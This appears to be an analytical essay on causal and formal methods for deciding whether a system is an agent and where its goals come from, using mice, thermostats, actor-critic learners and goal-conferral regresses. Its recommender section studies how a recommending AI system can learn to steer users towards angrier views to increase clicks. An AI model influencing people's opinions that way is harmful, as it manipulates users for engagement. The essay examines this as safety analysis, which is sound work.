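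They see this as an improvement on the method of Orseau and colleagues, which tests whether a goal describes behaviour more briefly than a mechanism does. That method uses only what a system actually does, so it may count the rock as an agent. It also works poorly for very simple behaviour. If a system makes a single choice between left and right, its policy is already so short that no goal could shorten the description, even though the policy can still change when the circumstances change.

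### Single outcomes and the rules behind them

In their main example, a mouse stands on the middle square of three and goes left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up on the side it chose with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips to the opposite side. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1.

Kenton and colleagues use two kinds of variable. An object-level variable records what happens on one run. Each object-level variable has a mechanism variable, which represents how the object-level variable depends on its causes.

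| Object-level variable | What it records | Its mechanism variable |
|---|---|---|
| D | The direction the mouse chooses | The mouse's decision rule |
| X | The square where it ends up | p, the chance that it doesn't slip |
| U | 1 if it gets the cheese, 0 if not | q, the chance that the cheese is on the right |

At the object level, D affects X and X affects U. The interesting question is whether any of the mechanisms affect each other.

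An experimenter can intervene on a variable or on its mechanism. If she puts the mouse in the left square on one run, she intervenes on X. The ice is as slippery as before, and the mouse can't adapt because it has already settled on a rule. If she resurfaces the floor and leaves it that way for hundreds of runs, she intervenes on the mechanism of X, and the mouse can get used to the new floor. In *Reasoning about Causality in Games*, Hammond, Fox and colleagues (2023) call the first kind of intervention post-policy, because it comes after the agents have chosen their policies, and the second kind pre-policy, because it comes before. *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (2024) extends the distinction to cases where each agent knows about some interventions and not others, as when two mice compete and only one has had time to learn that the cheese has moved.

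Causal modellers usually assume that mechanisms are independent. For example, altitude affects air temperature in the same way in every country, and changing how many people live on mountains would not change that. An agent's decision rule is an exception because it changes when other mechanisms do, so an arrow from one mechanism to another can be a sign of agency.

These arrows can appear to run backwards in time. The mouse moves before it finds the cheese, but the rule for where the cheese lies influences the rule for how the mouse moves, because the mouse has learned from earlier runs.

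### What the mouse does when the world changes

If the mouse chooses right, it gets the cheese either by staying on course when the cheese is on the right or by slipping when the cheese is on the left. The probability of success is

pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

Choosing left succeeds with probability 0.30, so a mouse that wants cheese will choose right. The advantage of right over left is (2p − 1)(2q − 1), which changes sign whenever p or q crosses one half.

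| Change | p | q | Success going right | Success going left | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.30 | Right |
| Swap the cheese | 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.70 | Left |
| Make the ice reverse most moves | 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.70 | Left |
| Both | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.30 | Right |

The mouse's rule therefore responds to both the cheese and the ice, but the two responses have different explanations. Suppose the experimenter disconnects the cheese from the mouse's position, so that a dispenser gives the mouse cheese on half of the runs wherever it ends up. Both choices then succeed half of the time, however slippery the floor is. Once the mouse has learned this, changes to the ice no longer affect its choice, because it cared about its position only as a means of getting cheese.

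MacDermott and colleagues' measure of fit can't establish this, because it never gives a means of this kind a lower score than its end. Breaking the connection between the means and the end provides evidence we couldn't get from watching the normal maze, however long we watched.

### Terminal edges

Kenton and colleagues generalise the dispenser experiment. They first find the arrows, which show where one variable directly influences another. To test for an arrow, they hold all the other variables fixed, vary the first and see whether the second changes. They repeat this for every pair and every setting of the remaining variables, because an influence might not show up in a single setting. For example, if the ice sends the mouse either way with equal probability, moving the cheese makes no difference to the best choice.

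They then ask which arrows between mechanisms are terminal. Take an arrow from the mechanism of an outcome W to the mechanism of a choice V. It is a terminal edge if it passes two checks:

1. The rule for V still responds to the mechanism of W after the experimenter has stopped W from affecting anything further. This shows that W matters for its own sake.
2. The rule for V stops responding to the mechanism of W after the experimenter has stopped V from affecting anything. This shows that V was responding because of what it could bring about.

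To stop a variable from having effects, as in the dispenser example, the experimenter gives everything directly downstream of it a new rule that ignores it, and lets the system learn about the change.

The arrow from the cheese to the mouse's rule passes both checks. It passes the first because nothing in the model lies downstream of getting the cheese, so there is nothing to disconnect and the response remains. It passes the second because, if the floor threw the mouse to the right on three runs out of four whatever the mouse chose, moving the cheese would no longer give it a reason to change its choice. The arrow from the ice to the mouse's rule fails the first check, as the dispenser showed.

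The second check excludes rules that change for no purpose. Suppose a weather service updates its formula for forecasting rain whenever the climate changes. If the formula still changed in the same way when nobody used the forecasts, something other than the forecasts' effects would be causing the updates.

The last step is to identify the agents from the graph. A variable is a decision if a terminal edge points to its mechanism, and a utility if a terminal edge leaves its mechanism. Decisions and utilities belong to the same agent if terminal edges link them, directly or through others. For the mouse, this gives one agent, with D as its decision and U as its utility. The rock has no terminal edges, so it is not an agent.

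Like the unsigned measure in the previous section, the graph doesn't show whether a system wants more of an outcome or less. A mouse that feared cheese would produce the same terminal edge as one that wanted it.

A negative result is also harder to interpret than a positive one. If the cheese has moved and the mouse still goes right, it may not care about cheese, or it may not have noticed the change. Kenton and colleagues require the experimenter to make changes in a way the system can respond to, but she may not know how to do that for an unfamiliar system.

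### What the correctness theorem assumes

Kenton and colleagues prove that their procedure recovers the right diagram for any system that consists of decisions, utilities and chance variables and satisfies five assumptions.

1. Each connected group of decisions and utilities belongs to a single agent, and contains at least one of each.
2. Whatever the experimenter changes, every agent chooses the best policy given everyone else's, in every situation that could arise.
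3. An agent that has several equally good policies always picks the same one.
4. Terminal edges point only to the mechanisms of decisions.
5. The experimenter can make any variable depend on its causes by any deterministic rule.

Requiring optimal policies is a version of the normative assumption that Armstrong and Mindermann said observers can't avoid. Real mice learn slowly and imperfectly, but the procedure can often work without perfect learning because it tests whether the policy changes, not whether it succeeds. Kenton and colleagues list weaker conditions under which it still finds a decision, such as that the outcome matters enough to the agent to shape its behaviour. Under those conditions, though, it may also mislabel some variables as decisions.

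The proof that the procedure never mistakes an ordinary variable for a decision simply appeals to the fourth assumption, that only agents have terminal edges. The theorem therefore shows that the procedure will find the agents if this assumption holds, but it doesn't establish the assumption itself.

The fifth assumption is realistic in a computer simulation, where a programmer can make the ice do anything, but much less so for a firm or an animal in the wild. The number of experiments is another obstacle. Ten variables with two values each form 90 ordered pairs, and each pair requires considering 256 settings of the other eight variables. In the discussion under zac_kenton's forum post *Discovering Agents* (2022), which summarises the work, Kenton estimates that the running time grows with the square of the number of variables. This estimate includes the pairs but not the settings, though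 he adds that faster methods exist for systems that meet further conditions. Tom Everitt, a co-author of the paper, replies there that practical algorithms are almost beside the point, because the work is mainly valuable for clarifying what words such as "influence", "incentive" and "agency" mean.

One of their own examples violates the first assumption. A robot assists a human whose preferences it can't observe directly. Both make a series of decisions, the robot learns about the preferences by watching the human, and they share a utility. Because terminal edges connect all of their decisions to that one utility, the procedure groups the human and the robot as a single agent. Kenton and colleagues think the arrows are right but the grouping rule is wrong. They suggest that one might separate the two by looking at what each remembers of its earlier decisions, but they leave this for later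 work. The mistake doesn't matter to someone who only wants to know what the pair is aiming at. It does matter to someone who wants to know whether the robot would keep helping if its preferences and the human's diverged, because the diagram no longer represents the robot as a separate agent.

The procedure can also miss an agent. Suppose a council wants fewer cars in the town centre and charges for parking there, but drivers discover the day's charge only when they leave. That day's charge can't influence where they have already parked, but charging works because drivers come to expect high charges and change their habits. If we hold the drivers' habits fixed, as the procedure does, no charge serves the council better than any other, so the council's rule doesn't respond and the charge appears to be a chance variable. Kenton and colleagues describe the general case, in which one agent can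 affect its utility only by affecting another agent's policy. This gap is serious because many incentives and threats work this way.

### A recommender that responds to how people change

The method has been used to correct a safety argument about AI. Some researchers worry that systems that recommend content will push people towards extreme views, because people with extreme views are easier to predict and so easier to keep clicking. Everitt and colleagues (2021) proposed rewarding the system for the clicks predicted by a model of the user's original opinions, instead of for actual clicks. Recommendations might still change the user's opinions, but the changed opinions wouldn't affect the reward. Everitt and colleagues concluded from their diagram that the system would have no incentive to change anyone's opinions.

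Kenton and colleagues ask where the predictions come from. Usually a developer trains the predictor on data about past users. If people who see angry articles become angrier and click on more of them, the past data will reflect this. The predictor will then forecast more clicks for angry articles, and the system will recommend them. If angry articles had bored people instead, the data, the predictions and the recommendations would all have been different.

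In the graph, one arrow runs from how users change to the rule for predicting clicks, and another runs from that rule to the recommendation policy. The system adapts its recommendations to how those recommendations change users. Kenton and colleagues say we can interpret this as the system influencing the user in a goal-directed way.

The graph supports the slightly weaker claim that the system can learn to exploit a change in people's opinions that its designers thought it would ignore. That is enough to undermine the claim that the design is safe, but it doesn't show that the system wants people to be angrier, even as a means. The policy responds to the way users change only through the predictor, so this response would vanish if someone kept the predictor fixed. There is also no terminal edge from the users' changed opinions to the recommendations.

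The original diagram also fits a system whose designers derive the predictor without data on how users react to recommendations, and there the troublesome arrow disappears. Two systems with the same object-level diagram can thus have different incentives, and we can tell them apart only by looking at their mechanisms. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the usual way of reading incentives from diagrams is reliable only when no mechanism except a decision's responds to any other mechanism.

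### When the modeller leaves something out

The procedure classifies only the variables it receives. If the modeller omits a utility, whatever leads directly to it will look like a utility instead. For example, if the mouse's diagram omits the cheese, the mouse will seem to want to be in the right-hand square for its own sake. If someone then moves the cheese, the mouse's preference between squares will seem to reverse for no reason. An unexplained reversal like this suggests that the model omits the system's real goal.

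Omitting a decision moves its label in the other direction, to whatever the decision directly affects. Kenton and colleagues illustrate both effects with a thermometer. A designer draws a blueprint, a workshop builds the thermometer, and its readings are correct or not. With all three variables, the blueprint is the decision and correct readings are the goal. Leaving out the blueprint makes the thermometer itself the decision, because a different temperature scale would have led to a different thermometer. Leaving out the readings instead keeps the blueprint as the decision, but the goal becomes producing a certain kind of thermometer. All three descriptions could be true of the same workshop.

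The modeller has to choose the variables, because the procedure doesn't supply them. Kenton and colleagues advise including things that an agent might use or value, and only variables whose values and mechanisms the modeller knows how to measure and change. The variables should also be logically independent. For example, "the room is above 20 degrees" and "the room is above 22 degrees" can't both appear, because no experimenter could make the second true and the first false. Variables can also be inside the system. MacDermott and colleagues hope to apply their measure to goals about a neural network's hidden states, which would draw on more than the network's behaviour.

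A diagram should also keep policies separate from ordinary variables. Langlois and Everitt (2021) studied agents whose actions a human can override, and drew the agent's policy as another event in the sequence. A reader could therefore think that the agent sees, before acting, whether the human has overridden it. In the version by Kenton and colleagues, the agent sees only the current state of the world, and an arrow runs from the mechanism of overriding to the agent's decision rule, because an agent that knows how people tend to override it will generally do better if it takes this into account.

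### One agent or two?

The number of agents can depend on the level of detail in the model. Reinforcement learning systems, which learn by trial and error from rewards, often combine a critic, which predicts how much reward each action will bring, with an actor, which picks the action with the highest predicted reward. When the two are modeled separately, the critic's utility is the accuracy of its predictions, and the actor's is the reward the critic predicts for the chosen action.

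Suppose that action 1 gives a reward of 3 and action 2 gives a reward of 1. The critic learns to predict these rewards, so the actor picks action 1. If the programmer reverses the rewards, the critic learns the new values and the actor switches to action 2. But if she freezes the critic's predictions before reversing the rewards, the actor keeps picking action 1, because it responds only to the critic. The procedure identifies the actor and the critic as two agents. The actor's goal doesn't directly involve reward. In a sense, the critic's goal isn't reward either, because accurately predicting a low reward meets it just as well as accurately predicting a high one.

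Yet the system as a whole clearly pursues reward. Paul Christiano raised this kind of case in 2019 as a problem for reading incentives from diagrams, since a plausible diagram with the critic as the only agent implies that the system has no incentive to influence the reward. Kenton and colleagues reply that this diagram is wrong because it doesn't treat the actor as an agent. They also offer a coarser diagram that leaves out the critic and its predictions and has a single agent, which chooses an action to obtain reward.

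They don't explain why the coarser diagram is legitimate. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) justifies it by defining when a coarse model is a faithful abstraction of a detailed one. The coarse model is faithful if intervening in the detailed model and then translating the result into coarse terms gives the same probabilities as translating the intervention first and carrying it out in the coarse model. In a strong abstraction, every intervention in the coarse model must also correspond to some intervention in the detailed one. The paper proves that the single-agent diagram is a strong abstraction of the actor and critic, and that its one agent chooses the best response to the reward.

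The proof covers only interventions that the coarse model can express. It doesn't cover freezing the critic, because the coarse model contains no critic. When the programmer freezes the predictions and reverses the rewards, the coarse model wrongly predicts that the system will switch to action 2. Describing the system as wanting reward therefore works well for predicting its response to changes in the environment, but poorly when someone might tamper with its parts.

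Jørgensen and colleagues also change how the theory represents goals. Kenton and colleagues treat a utility as a variable in the graph. Suppose one agent wants as many bicycles in the world as possible and another wants as few as possible. If each had a utility variable, nobody could change one without changing the other, since both depend by definition on the number of bicycles. Jørgensen and colleagues therefore keep the number of bicycles as a variable and treat each agent's utility as a function of it. The function also shows whether the agent wants more or fewer bicycles, which a terminal edge alone does not show.

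If any utility function is allowed, the trivial goals of the previous section return. All policies are equally good under a constant utility function, so the rock in the drainpipe counts as a perfect agent. Jørgensen and colleagues therefore call an agent non-trivial only if its policy differs between at least two settings of the other mechanisms. This restores the requirement that an agent adapt, which the rock does not meet.

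Jørgensen and colleagues prove that an agent can't appear at the coarse level if nothing at the detailed level adapts, provided that the coarse model is a strong abstraction and keeps all the information on which the supposed agent's behaviour depends. The thermostat set to 20 degrees shows why the model must keep this information. Suppose that the model records only whether the room is below 25 degrees. In winter, nearly all readings below 25 are also below 20, so the boiler is nearly always on for readings below 25. In summer, it is usually off for those readings. The thermostat would seem to change its policy with the seasons, although its rule never changed.

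Jørgensen and colleagues also test whether a group can count as an agent. In a simulation with five countries and 1,000 citizens, each country votes on how much to pollute. Citizens gain from their own country's pollution up to a point and suffer from the world's total. The researchers reduce individual citizens' preference for pollution and test whether a model whose only agents are the five countries can predict the result. They compare the model's error with the error from predicting no change.

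| Voting method | Error of the five-agent model | Error if one predicts no change |
|---|---|---|
| Vickrey-Clarke-Groves, which charges voters for the effect of their votes on others | 0.062 | 1.254 |
| The median citizen's choice | 0.142 | 1.248 |
| A dictator picked at random | 5.077 | 4.645 |

Treating countries as agents works very well in the model under the first two methods and fails under the third. This doesn't show that real countries are agents, because the simulated countries have utility functions of the same form as their citizens', and one of the model's simplifying assumptions is known to hold exactly for Vickrey-Clarke-Groves voting. A randomly chosen dictator is also hard to predict under any description, as the large error in the last column suggests. But the experiment shows how one could turn "this group acts as one agent" into a claim that can be true to different degrees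 and can be false.

### Is agency relative to a frame?

If the labels depend on the variables, perhaps there is no fact about whether a system is an agent until someone has chosen the variables. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) defend a general version of this claim in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*. They start from a definition on which an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts what it does to reach that goal. They argue that each of these conditions depends on a commitment the observer must make independently.

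- **The boundary.** The physicist Niels Bohr pointed out that a person's stick may count as part of the person or part of the surroundings, depending on the activity. Likewise, one can draw the boundary of a learning program around its whole neural network or only around the last few layers. The choice affects quantities such as which policy is optimal.
- **The source of action.** A wall that collapses under a wrecking ball isn't the source of its collapse, while a bird is the source of its wingbeats. To draw this distinction in a causal model, Abel and colleagues rely on Kenton and colleagues, whose answer depends on the chosen variables.
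- **The goal.** Since some goal fits any behaviour, even a broken thermostat's, one needs a further principle to say which goals are meaningful.
- **Adaptation.** A program that maps each situation to an action changes its action when the situation changes, but the map itself stays fixed. It counts as adaptive if one looks at the actions and not if one looks at the map.

Abel and colleagues call these commitments together a reference frame, and conclude that any measurement of a system's agency must be relative to one. They describe their argument as purely philosophical and leave a precise definition of a frame and a proof of the claim to future work.

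Kenton and colleagues agree about the variables. The abstract of the journal version, which Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2024) reprinted as *Discovering Agents (Abstract Reprint)*, adds to the earlier one the qualification that the procedure finds agents "given a set of variables and under certain assumptions". But the thermometer example alone wouldn't support the stronger conclusion that whether there is an agent depends on the frame, since all three modellers find an agent and disagree only about what it decides and wants. Kenton expects this pattern to be general. In the forum discussion he says he has no results yet, but thinks that whether a system contains any agency shouldn't depend on the level of detail, even if the number of agents does.

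That can't be true without restrictions, because a model with only one variable has no arrows and so no agents. Other exceptions are less artificial. For example, Kenton and colleagues find an agent in a thermostat together with the people who designed it, but not in the thermostat alone.

Abel and colleagues go too far, though, when they call the choice of frame arbitrary. If a modeller leaves out the cheese, the mouse's preferences seem to reverse without cause. Including the cheese explains the reversal, which is a reason to prefer that frame for predicting what mice do. They themselves suggest that predictive or explanatory power might guide the choice, although they leave open which principles for choosing are defensible.

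In physics, two observers in relative motion disagree about a train's speed, but a formula converts one answer into the other. Abel and colleagues have no such formula for agency. The abstractions of Jørgensen and colleagues are a first step towards one, since they can be used to determine when a claim about agents in one model is faithful to another. Where no faithful translation exists, two modellers who disagree about the agents may be making incompatible predictions that an experiment could decide between.

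### What counts as a mechanism?

Even after choosing the right variables, a modeller has to decide which of them are mechanisms. Ryan Carey, who worked with Everitt on the earlier analysis of incentives, objects in the forum discussion that nothing in a physical system distinguishes mechanisms from other variables. He asks whether a spinal reflex is a policy, whether an ant's decision to fight comes from a representation of a desire to save its queen, and how accurate the ant's expectations about the battle must be before they count as representing the effects of fighting.

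The last question arises because an action can't influence the policy that produced it. Whatever shapes the policy must come before the action and can at best represent what the action will do. Carey doubts that these questions have objectively right answers. He thinks the definition makes it clearer how hard it is to identify agents, but doesn't provide a full procedure for identifying them.

Everitt accepts that the formalism needs the division, and replies that one can obtain it by watching the same situation repeat. He refers to an example in the paper's appendix. A program repeatedly chooses between the arms of a slot machine, each with its own chance of paying out, and learns from the results. One can derive the mechanisms in three steps:

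1. Draw two rounds, each with a choice of arm and a reward. The program's policy in round two depends on the arm and reward in round one, because it learns from them.
2. Remove the choice and reward of round one from the drawing. The machine's payout rule influenced the policy in round two by way of that reward, so an arrow now runs directly from the payout rule to the policy.
3. Merge the payout rules of the two rounds into one variable and the policies into another. To observe the merged policy is to observe the policy in round two. To intervene on it is to set the policy in both rounds.

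The resulting graph has an arrow from the payout rule to the program's policy. The arrow is terminal because the reward has no further effects. The modeller needed to know only which events recur from round to round. Variables that change within a round are object-level, and those that stay fixed within a round but can change between rounds are mechanisms.

This answer works well for slot machines and for mice that return to the same maze every day. It is less helpful when a system makes a decision only once, or when rounds have no clear beginning and end. It also depends on what the system can see during a round. If the mouse can smell which side the cheese is on, the rule "go towards the smell" is best whichever side the cheese is usually on. Swapping the usual side then changes where the mouse goes but not its rule, so that experiment no longer reveals any adaptation. Ice that reversed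 most of the mouse's moves would still reveal it, because the mouse would learn to go away from the smell.

A trained network that follows the smell but can no longer learn would fail even that test, though it would follow the cheese from side to side as well as the mouse does. The network adapts if we treat each new smell as setting a new policy for that run, but not if we treat the smell as an input to a fixed policy. The same ambiguity affects a system that reads a description of the ice, reasons about it and changes its plan before moving. We can describe this process as one fixed rule with a very long input, or as a rule that the system revises as it thinks. We can't choose between such descriptions by repetition alone, because both fit everything the system does.

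Asked about reflexes, Everitt answers that a spinal reflex would have been different if humans had evolved in a different world, so it reflects a kind of decision by evolution. He says the same of the ant. He wants to separate such cases from "proper agents", which are agentic in themselves and don't merely inherit their agency from the process that made them. He thinks humans qualify, because we can adapt to a new environment without evolving again, and that the ant probably doesn't quite qualify. He calls these thoughts half-developed.

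## Find where the formalism stops asking for causes

An ordinary thermostat connected to a cooling unit keeps making a cold room colder. Kenton and colleagues conclude from a case like this that a thermostat is not an agent, because its policy doesn't adapt when its actions begin to have a different effect. But if its designers had known that the switch would control a cooling unit, they would probably have adapted the design so that the switch closed above 20 degrees instead of below. Kenton and colleagues therefore count the thermostat together with its creation process, the work that produced it, as an agent.

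They treat learned policies in the same way. A robot might learn by trial and error that pressing the left of two buttons charges its battery. Its developers then freeze its policy. If someone later swaps the wires behind the buttons, the robot keeps pressing the left one until its battery is flat. If the developers had trained it with the wires swapped, it would have learned to press the right one. The training process passes the test for agency because it adapts, while the frozen policy generally fails. Kenton and colleagues admit that having to consider how a system came about may seem inconvenient, but they think it is an important insight that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that created them.

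A thermostat plus its creation process is an odd thing to call an agent. The designers may have died decades ago, and then nothing in the combined system will respond if a landlord installs a cooling unit today. The claim has to be about the past, that the designers would have produced a different thermostat if the equipment had been different when they were at work. It is also unclear how much of the creation process to include, since the designers had teachers and employers, and their species evolved to prefer certain temperatures. Kenton and colleagues stop at the designers because that is far enough back to find something that adapts.

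### Inherited and proper agency

Everitt meant his idea of a "proper agent" to exclude systems that merely inherit their agency, such as the spinal reflex and the thermostat. *Agency from a causal perspective*, a later essay he wrote with MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, replaces this division with degrees. It borrows a scale from Dennett, on which Darwinian agents adapt by evolution, Skinnerian agents by experience, Popperian agents by planning and Gregorian agents by learning from others. For example, a person can respond to cold weather by fetching a coat, but a species needs many generations to evolve thicker fur. The essay places language models at the Gregorian end because they learn a great deal from human writing in training and can learn more from a prompt.

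MacDermott and colleagues suggest measuring how fast a system adapts by making changes of different durations. If the wires stay swapped for an afternoon, a robot that is still learning might adjust, but a frozen one won't. If they stay swapped for five years, the manufacturer will probably bring out a new model that presses the right-hand button.

Everitt's distinction between proper agents and other systems depends on whether the process that rewrites the policy lies inside the system, not on speed alone. A ministry may take years to change a policy that has stopped working, but it makes the change itself. A population of bacteria can evolve resistance to a drug within weeks without any single bacterium having to change. Whether the process counts as inside depends on where the modeller draws the system's boundary. A robot that carries its learning program on board adapts by itself. If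 the same program runs on the manufacturer's server, the robot adapts by itself only if we count the server as part of it.

A system that adapts by itself may still have got its goal from elsewhere. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) distinguishes autonomy in means, the ability to find one's own way to a specified goal, from autonomy in ends, the ability to generate one's own goals. Its notion of "functional agency" requires only autonomy in means, and it excludes thermostats for the same reason that Kenton and colleagues do. The robot that keeps learning has autonomy in means, since it will find the right button however often someone swaps the wires, but it seeks a charged battery because its developers rewarded it for having one.

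People qualify as proper agents in Everitt's sense because they can cope with a colder climate by making coats and boilers, without evolving again. But evolution presumably gave them their liking for warmth. So proper agency doesn't show that a goal is underived, and the regress can begin again with the goals of proper agents.

### The regress as a rule

To find out exactly where the regress goes wrong, we can write it as a rule. Let G be the set of systems that have goals. The rule is

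x is in G if and only if something in G conferred a goal on x.

Suppose there are n systems, and no chain of conferral runs in a circle. Then nothing is in G. The proof is short:

1. Assume that some system, x₁, is in G.
2. By the rule, something in G conferred a goal on x₁. Call it x₂. Something in G conferred a goal on x₂ in turn, and so on.
3. After n + 1 names, at least two must belong to the same system, because there are only n systems.
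4. That system lies on a circle of conferral, which contradicts the assumption that there are none. So x₁ was not in G after all.

We can also run the argument forwards, starting with natural selection, which shaped an engineer, who designed a thermostat. Nothing gave natural selection a goal, so by the rule it has none. The engineer got his goals from something without goals, so he has none either, and neither does his thermostat. By the same reasoning, a theorist who applies the rule has no goal in doing so.

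Now suppose that two systems, A and B, conferred goals on each other and that nothing else did. There are four possibilities.

| Who has a goal | Consistent with the rule? |
|---|---|
| Neither | Yes. Nothing with a goal conferred one on either |
| A only | No. A has a goal and conferred one on B, so B must have one too |
| B only | No. B has a goal and conferred one on A, so A must have one too |
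| Both | Yes. Each got its goal from something that has one |

Mathematicians call the two consistent answers fixed points, because applying the rule to either set returns that set. The smallest fixed point is the empty set and the largest contains both systems. So the circle allows A and B to have goals, but it can't be the reason they do, since it is equally consistent with their having none.

This holds for larger networks too. The empty set satisfies the rule however many circles there are. In a finite network, the largest set that satisfies it contains every system that is in a circle or got its goal, directly or through others, from a system in one. An endless chain of designers has the same problem as a circle, because the rule allows either all of its members or none of them to have goals.

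A circle also doesn't settle what the goals are. Imagine two window-cleaning robots that copy their goals into each other every night. The arrangement is equally stable whether both aim at clean windows or both aim at dirty ones, so their goal depends on which one was there on the first night. Once we add dates, the circle becomes a chain in which A on Monday gave B its goal for Tuesday, and the chain leads back to whoever first programmed the robots. People who want a circle to end the regress usually have organisms in mind, whose parts keep one another going, and they need to show that an organism is not just another chain of this kind.

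### Circular definitions that work

In the mathematics of goal ascription, McGregor and colleagues describe both policies and environments as transducers. A transducer assigns a probability to each possible output, and once it has produced an output and received an input, it becomes another transducer. This definition is circular, because it defines transducers in terms of transducers and has no starting case, but it is still legitimate.

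An ordinary definition by induction has a base case. For the natural numbers, the base case is that zero is a natural number, and the rule is that adding one to any natural number gives another. Without the base case, the smallest set that satisfied the definition would be empty, just as the smallest solution of the goal rule is empty. McGregor and colleagues use coinduction, which in effect takes the largest solution instead. It suits objects that go on forever, such as a process without a last step.

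A thermostat can be written as two transducers that refer to each other:

- **On** outputs "on". It then turns into On if the reading is below 20, and otherwise into Off.
- **Off** outputs "off". It then turns into On if the reading is below 20, and otherwise into Off.

This is a circle with two members, like A and B above, but it fully determines what the thermostat does because each line also contains an output, which isn't circular. If we delete the outputs, we are left with two objects that turn into each other and nothing to tell them apart. The rule for goals is like this from the start, because it only passes goals along without adding anything.

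So coinduction doesn't successfully defend the claim that every goal comes from another goal. McGregor and colleagues don't use it for that purpose; they use it to define processes, and remark that they could have reached the same results by other methods. In their framework, the theorist introduces a goal by attaching a success signal to an imagined environment, and conferral plays no part in this.

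### Four ways out

Anyone who thinks that at least some systems have goals, in whatever sense, has to change the rule or choose between its solutions. The possibilities are limited. If we start from a system with a goal and trace conferral backwards through a finite network, we either come back to a system we have already met or reach one whose goal came from nothing with a goal. If we come back, the explanation rests on a loop. If we stop, we can say one of three things about the system where we stopped:

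- It has its goal because of facts that involve no goals. These facts form a base for all the others.
- It has its goal, and there is no more to be said. The goal is primitive.
- It has no goal of its own, but an observer ascribes one to it.

The second exit described at the start of the report, that some goals rest on facts other than conferral, covered only the base. Stating the rule formally makes it clear why people so easily mistake a primitive for a base. In both cases we choose a set B of starting points and write

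x is in G if and only if x is in B, or something in G conferred a goal on x.

If B contains only the engineer, then G contains the engineer and the thermostat, and this is the only solution when there are no loops. The mathematics is the same whether a theorist describes B by facts about brains or evolution, or simply lists its members. But a theorist who lists the engineer without saying why can't use the list to work out whether a new case, such as a trained network, belongs in B too.

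This also restricts what can serve as a base. A system's present structure and its history are candidates, because we can at least try to describe them without mentioning goals. A designer's intention can't belong to the base, because intending something already involves having a goal. The intention can explain why a thermostat aims at 20 degrees, but the designer's own goals still need an explanation.

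### Adding the designer moves the question up

With the causal method of the previous section, a modeller can try to explain a system's goal by adding its designer to the diagram. A diagram of only the thermostat, the equipment and the room contains no agent. If we add the designer's choice of blueprint, the designer becomes an agent whose utility is, say, a room at the set temperature. This explains the thermostat's behaviour, but the diagram doesn't show why the designer values such rooms.

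We can add the firm that employs her. Before she starts work, she reads a contract that promises a bonus for every satisfied customer. The contract is the firm's decision, and it explains why satisfied customers matter to her. The firm's utility is profit, but the diagram doesn't show why the firm values profit. If we add shareholders who appoint managers to raise their dividends, the diagram still won't show why the shareholders value dividends.

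| What the diagram contains | Agents | Utility left unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| Thermostat, equipment, room | None | None |
| The same, with the designer | Designer | A room at the set temperature |
| The same, with the firm | Designer, firm | Profit |
| The same, with the shareholders | Designer, firm, shareholders | Dividends |

This follows because Kenton and colleagues assume that every agent has at least one decision and at least one utility. Explaining one agent's utility by another agent's decision therefore introduces another utility. The extra agents are still useful because, with the firm in the diagram, we can predict that the designer will change the thermostat if customers begin to prefer 18 degrees. But adding agents always leaves at least one utility unexplained unless the diagram contains a cycle.

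Another extension adds layers instead of agents. People sometimes have preferences about their preferences, as when a smoker wishes she didn't want cigarettes. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that one could model this by giving mechanism variables their own mechanism variables. The new layer could show how the smoker's wish changes her desire for cigarettes, but we would need another layer to show where the wish came from.

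Suppose the chain reaches natural selection. A species in a cold climate evolves thicker fur because animals with thick fur leave more offspring. If the climate changed so that animals with thin fur left more offspring, the species would evolve thin fur. If fur made no difference to the number of offspring, selection would not alter the fur in response to changes in what determines that number. The arrow from offspring to fur therefore passes both checks for a terminal edge, with generations in place of the rounds of a slot machine.

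This means that either natural selection is an agent whose utility is offspring, or Kenton and colleagues are wrong to assume that only agents' decisions have incoming terminal edges. Everitt's remark that a reflex reflects a decision by evolution supports the first option. Selection fits the method only loosely, because their theorem requires reliably finding the best policy and selection doesn't do that. But detecting a decision requires only that the outcome shapes behaviour and that the policy can respond.

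Whichever option one takes, nobody had to give natural selection offspring as a goal. Traits whose carriers leave more offspring become more common, and that explains the response without mentioning another goal. This is the kind of answer the fifth requirement demands when it asks what conferred the goal. Yet the diagram shows offspring exactly as it showed profit, as a utility whose mechanism has no arrow pointing to it. The diagram doesn't distinguish a chain that ends at a good stopping place from one that ends only because the modeller stopped there, so the modeller has to give the reason separately.

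### Where each formalism stops

A reader can check any formalism the same way, by finding what its user must supply before it returns a goal and asking whether the formalism explains that input. Two further theories deliberately leave the origin of goals aside.

In *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026), an AI system counts as autonomous if nobody retains authority over how it pursues its goals. The goals may come from the system itself, its construction, training or a transfer. Suppose two owners write identical goals into identical systems, but only one keeps the power to revoke the goals. That owner has a delegated agent, and the other has an autonomous one. This classification is sensible for finding out who can still stop a system, but it doesn't depend on where the goals came from, so it can't explain how the system came to have them.

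The other is Kolchinsky and Wolpert's (2018) theory of semantic information, which concerns the information about its surroundings that a system needs to survive. In lecture slides, Baltieri counts it as a strength that one can replace survival with another goal, and as a limitation that the theory doesn't specify a goal. The limitation follows from the strength, because a theory that works equally well for any goal can't show which goal a system has. Baltieri adds that the theory assumes we already know what the agent is.

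| Formalism | What its user must supply | Way out |
|---|---|---|
| Causal discovery of agents (Kenton and colleagues) | The mechanism of the last utility | Primitive |
| MEG, the measure of how well a goal predicts behaviour | The utility function, or the variables it may depend on | Observer |
| Agents and devices (Orseau and colleagues) | The weight of each hypothesis before the evidence | Observer |
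| Planners and rewards (Armstrong and Mindermann) | Normative assumptions about rationality and rewards | Observer |
| Teleo-environments (McGregor and colleagues) | The choice among permissible ascriptions | Observer |
| Reference frames (Abel and colleagues) | A principle for telling meaningful goals from trivial ones | Observer |
| Functional agency (*Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory*) | The specified goal | Primitive |
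| Semantic information (Kolchinsky and Wolpert) | The agent, and survival or some other goal | Primitive |
| Retained authority (*When Intelligence Becomes Agency*) | The goals, whatever their origin | Primitive |

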